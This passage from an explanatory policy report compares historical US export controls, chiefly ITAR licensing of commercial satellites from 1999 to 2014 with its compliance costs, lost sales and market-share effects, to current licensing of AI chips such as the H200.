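In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, known as FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this old code. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick vulnerable software into using a 512-bit key, even though both sides supported stronger ones. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the data. Software companies had to remove from their products a weakness they no longer had any legal reason to include.

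### What today's chip licences have in common with these cases

The customer checks for H200 exports to China resemble those of 1985. Both make an exporter responsible for buyers it does not control, which gives it a reason to drop small customers. But a distribution licence let a company ship repeatedly to friendly countries, whereas an exporter of H200s to China must accept a volume cap and may still be refused a licence. Companies in the 1980s therefore got much more in return for their compliance work. The government also took no share of the sale under any of the three earlier systems.

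A fixed limit, whether in MTOPS or TPP, becomes easier to exceed as chips improve. Ordinary computers overtook the old MTOPS limits partly because many companies could make such computers. Only a few companies can design or manufacture a leading AI chip, so the government can keep a TPP limit useful for longer. BIS has kept its main TPP limit unchanged since 2022, even while allowing some H200 sales to China.

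No current chip licence directs companies' research as the encryption policy did, since the January 2026 conditions concern existing chips and their buyers. The proposed Chip Security Act would come closer to doing so by requiring security functions like key recovery, which some customers might want and others might distrust.

AI chips would be much harder for foreign companies to copy than encryption software. A Swiss firm could recreate PGP from a book, but a company with the full design of an H200 would still need an advanced foundry to make it. That makes it easier for the United States to insist on a security function. Mistakes are also harder to correct in chips, because a flaw in the hardware could remain in data centres until their owners replaced the chips.

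## What happened to satellite makers under arms-export licensing?

The US government moved satellites from civilian to arms-export licensing on a known date and reversed most of the change fifteen years later. This makes it easier to compare sales before and after the change for satellites than for computers or encryption.

In 1996 the Commerce Department took over the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department, but Congress returned satellites and all related equipment to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999. The reversal followed the failure of a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite. Engineers from the satellite companies Loral and Hughes had reviewed China's investigation of the failure and suggested other possible causes. The Defense Department believed they had very likely led China to the true fault, according to the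 Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

The State Department licenses munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Once the law classified satellites as munitions, every satellite part became a munition too, even a simple bolt, as Chao (2009) told Congress in *Written Testimony*.

### What a company had to do

The rules applied at every stage of a sale. Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, describe most of the steps in this table:

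| Stage | What the American company needed |
|---|---|
| First technical talks or bid | A technical-assistance agreement, approved by the State Department |
| Meeting with a foreign customer | A Defense Department monitor, at the company's expense |
| Contract of $50 million or more | Notice to Congress at least 30 days before the licence |
| Investigation of a failure | A further licence |
| Return of a foreign part after repair | A further licence |

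The threshold for notifying Congress was higher for NATO members and other major allies, and the government could waive the requirement for a monitor for them. One company told the Commerce Department that monitors could cost more than $300,000 on a single international programme. Companies also had to request a monitor 45 days before an overseas meeting.

Delays did more damage to the space industry than refusals. The State Department refused only about 1 per cent of the industry's applications between 2003 and 2006, but the average wait for a technical-assistance agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. If a customer allowed 90 days for bids, a typical American company could have taken part in 2003 but not in 2006. The backlog extended well beyond satellites, and by late 2006 the department had more than 10,000 open arms-export cases, according to the House Committee on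 Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009).

Some steps also blocked each other. One subcontractor said that foreign customers would not sign a contract until the government had notified Congress, but the government would not notify Congress until there was a contract.

### Compliance costs and lost sales

In February 2007 the Commerce Department sent a survey to 274 space companies and business units, and 202 replied. It asked about sales, staff, research, licence applications and sales lost because of licensing. The law required an answer, so the results depend less on who chose to reply than those of most industry surveys, though companies could still have exaggerated their losses.

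Export compliance cost these companies an average of $49 million a year from 2003 to 2006. They employed about 150 export-control staff in 2003 and 220 in 2006, while their foreign sales hardly changed. Reported lost sales were much larger, at $588 million a year, or 12 times the compliance cost. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's total sales but equal to about 17 per cent of its foreign sales:

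$2.35 billion lost ÷ $13.6 billion sold abroad = 0.17

Small suppliers had the heaviest costs relative to their exports. The figures below are for 2006:

| Type of company | Replies | Compliance cost as a share of foreign sales | Foreign sales per export-control employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors, which sell finished satellites, launches or services | 40 | 1.1 per cent | $16.6 million |
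| Makers of major components | 82 | 1.9 per cent | $6.4 million |
| Makers of simpler parts and materials | 80 | 7.7 per cent | $1.3 million |

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Many small suppliers sell parts to American prime contractors, which then export them inside satellites. The supplier may have to do compliance work for those parts, but their sale does not count as a foreign sale.

Sixteen per cent of companies said they had decided not to apply for export licences in future, and a quarter or more of each group had considered selling only to American customers.

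Lost sales did not closely track the delays. Reported losses fell from $712 million in 2003 to $511 million in 2006, even though the wait for a technical-assistance agreement doubled. A few large contracts could explain this. According to The Space Review, a big communications satellite costs $200 million to $500 million, so the whole industry's annual loss equalled the price of between one and three satellites.

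The Commerce Department repeated the survey on a larger scale for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). It received 3,780 replies, 995 of them from organisations that used the export control system for space products. Of those 995, 35 per cent reported losing sales to foreign competitors because of the controls. They estimated their lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion over four years, or at most $500 million a year. That is less than in the first survey, despite nearly 19 times as many replies, but the two totals are hard to compare because the second survey asked for ranges instead of amounts and covered Commerce Department controls as well as ITAR.

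Respondents to the second survey also chose which of eight harmful effects applied to them. Such a list may prompt complaints, and it gave companies no way to report that the controls had kept their technology from a rival. The most common effect, chosen by 336 organisations, was that they had avoided exporting items subject to ITAR. Some of this was over-compliance. One large company found the rules too hard to interpret, so it refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier that said the parts were not controlled.

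### The CSIS working group

Between the two surveys, a group of 16 people prepared CSIS's *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base* (2008). The group interviewed officials, companies and foreign agencies but took its economic data from the 2007 survey, so the report is not a third independent measurement. It concluded that the controls had harmed national security and the industry, especially smaller suppliers. Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive who co-chaired the group, argued in *Record Testimony* (2009) that the controls had also spurred countries such as India to develop their own space technology.

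Several members came from companies or groups that wanted looser rules, including the satellite maker Orbital Sciences and the Aerospace Industries Association. The association endorsed the report the week it came out, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008). Other members had worked in the Defense and State Departments. Chao, another chairman, told Congress that his consulting firm had no satellite clients. He also conceded that the controls might have slowed foreign space programmes or made them more expensive, which was part of the controls' purpose.

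### Satellites without American parts

A single American component brought a whole foreign satellite under ITAR. European manufacturers therefore had a reason to replace even cheap, ordinary American parts, and they began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites.

One advantage of building satellites without American parts was access to Chinese rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *United States Space Policy* reports that the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch such a satellite on a Chinese Long March in 2010, and that China's launch bids were as much as 40 per cent below Western ones. If a Western launch costs $100 million and a Chinese one $60 million, the buyer saves money as long as replacing the American parts adds less than $40 million to the satellite's price. An American supplier could then lose an order for a $1 million part even if its part was the best and cheapest.

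Governments helped develop the substitutes. American companies told the Commerce Department that the European Space Agency had instructed European firms to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid to develop competing products. One redesign of an instrument that helps spacecraft navigate by the stars replaced American components with French ones.

It is less clear how many sales this marketing won. General Robert Dickman, who led the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told the House Committee on Science and Technology that he believed it had been the stated deciding factor in six satellite purchases. He thought the greater damage was to component suppliers. Van Atta and colleagues, working with limited data, found no clear loss among those suppliers. American component makers had sold little in Europe before 1999 and had since increased their share of other foreign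 markets.

### How far did the American market share fall?

Every measure shows a fall, but some show one twice as large as others:

| What the measure covers | Source | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including governments' | Air Force Research Laboratory | 63 per cent (1996–98) | 42 per cent (2002–06) |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | Air Force Research Laboratory | 84 per cent (1994–98) | 65 per cent (2002–06) |
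| Geosynchronous ones only | Air Force Research Laboratory | 72 per cent (1994–98) | 62 per cent (2002–06) |
| Geosynchronous satellites, by prime contractor | Van Atta and colleagues | 68 per cent (1995–99) | 58 per cent (2000–06) |

Geosynchronous satellites are large, and their orbits match the Earth's rotation. In the late 1990s American companies also launched many smaller satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks, which raised the American share of all launches. For example, if the world launches 60 large satellites, 42 of them American, and 40 small ones, all American, the American share is 82 per cent. If the small networks are then complete and need no more launches, the share drops to 70 per cent, even though foreign companies sell no more satellites than before.

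The revenue measure has a different problem. Governments usually buy satellites at home, so a large European or Chinese government programme reduces the American share even if no American company could have won the work. The fall of about 10 percentage points in geosynchronous satellites is the best guide, because companies from different countries competed for many of those orders.

### Did licensing cause the fall?

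The rules changed just as the market turned down. Satellite operators had too much capacity, partly because the average satellite had become about nine times as capable as one launched in 1990. But a slump reduces everyone's sales, so it does not by itself explain why American companies lost share. American satellite revenue averaged $6.6 billion a year in 1996–98 and $4.2 billion in 2002–06. Dividing by the American share gives world revenue of about $10.5 billion and then $10 billion. If American companies had kept their 63 per cent of the smaller market, they would have earned:

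$10 billion × 0.63 = $6.3 billion

The smaller market therefore accounts for only about $0.3 billion of the $2.4 billion fall. The rest came from the lower share, though part of that reflects foreign governments' purchases and the end of the telephone networks.

European competition explains more. EADS and Alcatel entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, before the rules changed. By 2008 their satellites differed little from American ones in performance or reliability, according to Van Atta and colleagues.

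The same researchers looked at which customers had switched, to separate the effects of licensing from those of competition. They found that only one major buyer, the Canadian operator Telesat, had permanently left American manufacturers after 1999. Telesat had bought fifteen American satellites before the change and then bought its next three from the European company Astrium. It told the American seller, "We will not buy from US due to export controls." Arabsat also blamed ITAR for not buying American, but it had never bought an American satellite. Eutelsat had always bought European ones. The researchers concluded that there was "little quantitative evidence" that the controls had reduced American manufacturers' success abroad.

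This test would miss losses from customers that split their orders between the two regions, or from American companies that cut their prices to make up for the delay. The later period in the comparison also begins with satellites launched in 2000. Satellites take several years to build, so customers had ordered many of those before the rules changed, which would make the effect of licensing look smaller.

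The same time lag also weakens the case for blaming the controls. Many of the satellites launched between 1994 and 1998 were ordered before 1996, while the State Department still handled licensing, yet American companies dominated the market. State Department licensing was therefore not enough to drive buyers away while they had few alternatives, although the government applied the rules more strictly after the late 1990s.

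The American share rose from 37 per cent in 2005 to 75 per cent in 2006 under the same rules, which adds to the uncertainty about the effect of licensing. Licensing probably lost American companies some sales, as the Telesat case shows, and made European satellites more attractive, but the evidence does not support blaming it for most of the fall.

### Did the companies do less research?

The surveyed companies increased their self-funded research spending by 32 per cent, from $965 million in 2003 to $1,271 million in 2006. Their total sales rose faster, by 44 per cent, but much of that growth came from satellite services, which involve little research. Compliance spending was too small to make much difference to these research budgets. If the companies had spent all $49 million a year on research instead, their self-funded research spending would have been about 4 per cent higher.

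American manufacturers compared less well on new products. Manufacturers build each satellite on a basic model called a bus. American companies had introduced no new bus since Boeing's 702 in 1999, while European companies had introduced three in five years and were developing a fourth. Licensing may not explain the whole gap, because European governments invested directly in commercial satellite technology and American manufacturers had little reason to launch a new model during a slump.

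The controls influenced which projects organisations chose. In the 2014 assessment, 100 organisations said they had changed their research spending because of the controls, including 28 per cent of universities that used the export control system and 9 per cent of companies. Universities employ and teach many foreign researchers, and sharing controlled technology with them can require a licence. One large company dropped a joint project with a British firm because it expected ITAR to cover the product. Another very large company set up research centres abroad to work on products free of ITAR, so some research moved to other countries rather than ending.

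Van Atta and colleagues found a related problem among makers of advanced materials. Some hesitated to accept Defense Department research money because ITAR, which was meant to protect the military, could then restrict the commercial products that came out of the work.

### The 2014 reform

Congress had put satellites on the munitions list, so the president needed its permission to remove them. In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported on the risks of doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. Congress gave permission in early 2013. The Commerce Department had published the new rules by 13 May 2014, when SatNews reported on them in *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*.

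Most commercial communications satellites and hundreds of thousands of specific parts moved to Commerce Department licensing. Satellites with purely military functions and sixteen critical technologies stayed under ITAR. Companies could now ship many items to NATO members and close allies without a licence. When they still needed a Commerce licence, it was free, lasted four years and did not require a purchase order first.

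If arms licensing caused much of the industry's decline, American sales should have recovered after the reform. Both surveys were done before the reform, so they don't show whether sales rose or compliance work fell, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could only predict the results. It found that 13 of the industry's top 20 foreign markets would qualify for the licence exception. It also found that 1,288 organisations selling potentially affected products did not yet use the export control system, though many of them may never have had a foreign customer. The bureau was assessing a reform that would give it the licensing work.

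Even good data from later years would need careful interpretation. Total licence applications should fall because many exports no longer need a licence, but the Commerce Department's count could rise as it takes over cases from the State Department. Launch numbers would also be misleading because SpaceX has since launched thousands of satellites for its own internet network. Iridium also launched satellites for its own network in the 1990s, though on a much smaller scale.

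A weak recovery after the reform would not prove that the old rules had been harmless. A European manufacturer that has paid to develop and test its own component has little reason to return to an American supplier. The reform also kept a policy of denying exports to China, so European companies that wanted to use Chinese rockets probably still had reason to avoid American parts.

### Why AI chips are different

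Satellite buyers could switch suppliers because European companies such as Astrium offered close substitutes. Nvidia's customers have had fewer alternatives. In most countries no other supplier has matched its combination of chips and software, and in China Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to meet demand. AI companies facing a licensing delay may therefore wait rather than switch.

The effect of a lost sale also depends on spare capacity. Satellite makers had too few orders after 1999, so a lost sale left engineers and factories idle. Nvidia has often had more orders than it could fill, which lets it sell the chips to another customer when a licence is refused.

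American technology is also harder to avoid in an AI chip than in a satellite, because US rules can apply through the software and equipment used to make the chip. To offer the equivalent of an ITAR-free satellite, a foreign company would have to replace much of the industry's chipmaking equipment as well as the chip.

The satellite case is therefore a better guide for American companies that sell replaceable parts or tools to chipmakers. Their customers can look for another supplier, as satellite manufacturers did.

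The satellite case may also show what happens when controls reach friendly countries. ITAR imposed much the same process on France and Canada as on China, which gave allied governments a reason to pay for substitutes. The AI chip rules have mostly spared close allies, but since November 2026 companies have needed licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore and three other countries. If those licences are slow, buyers there will have more reason to support an alternative to Nvidia.

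Such an alternative could take years to appear in sales figures. The satellite rules had been in force for almost eight years when the Commerce Department sent out its 2007 survey, while the AI chip controls are only four years old.
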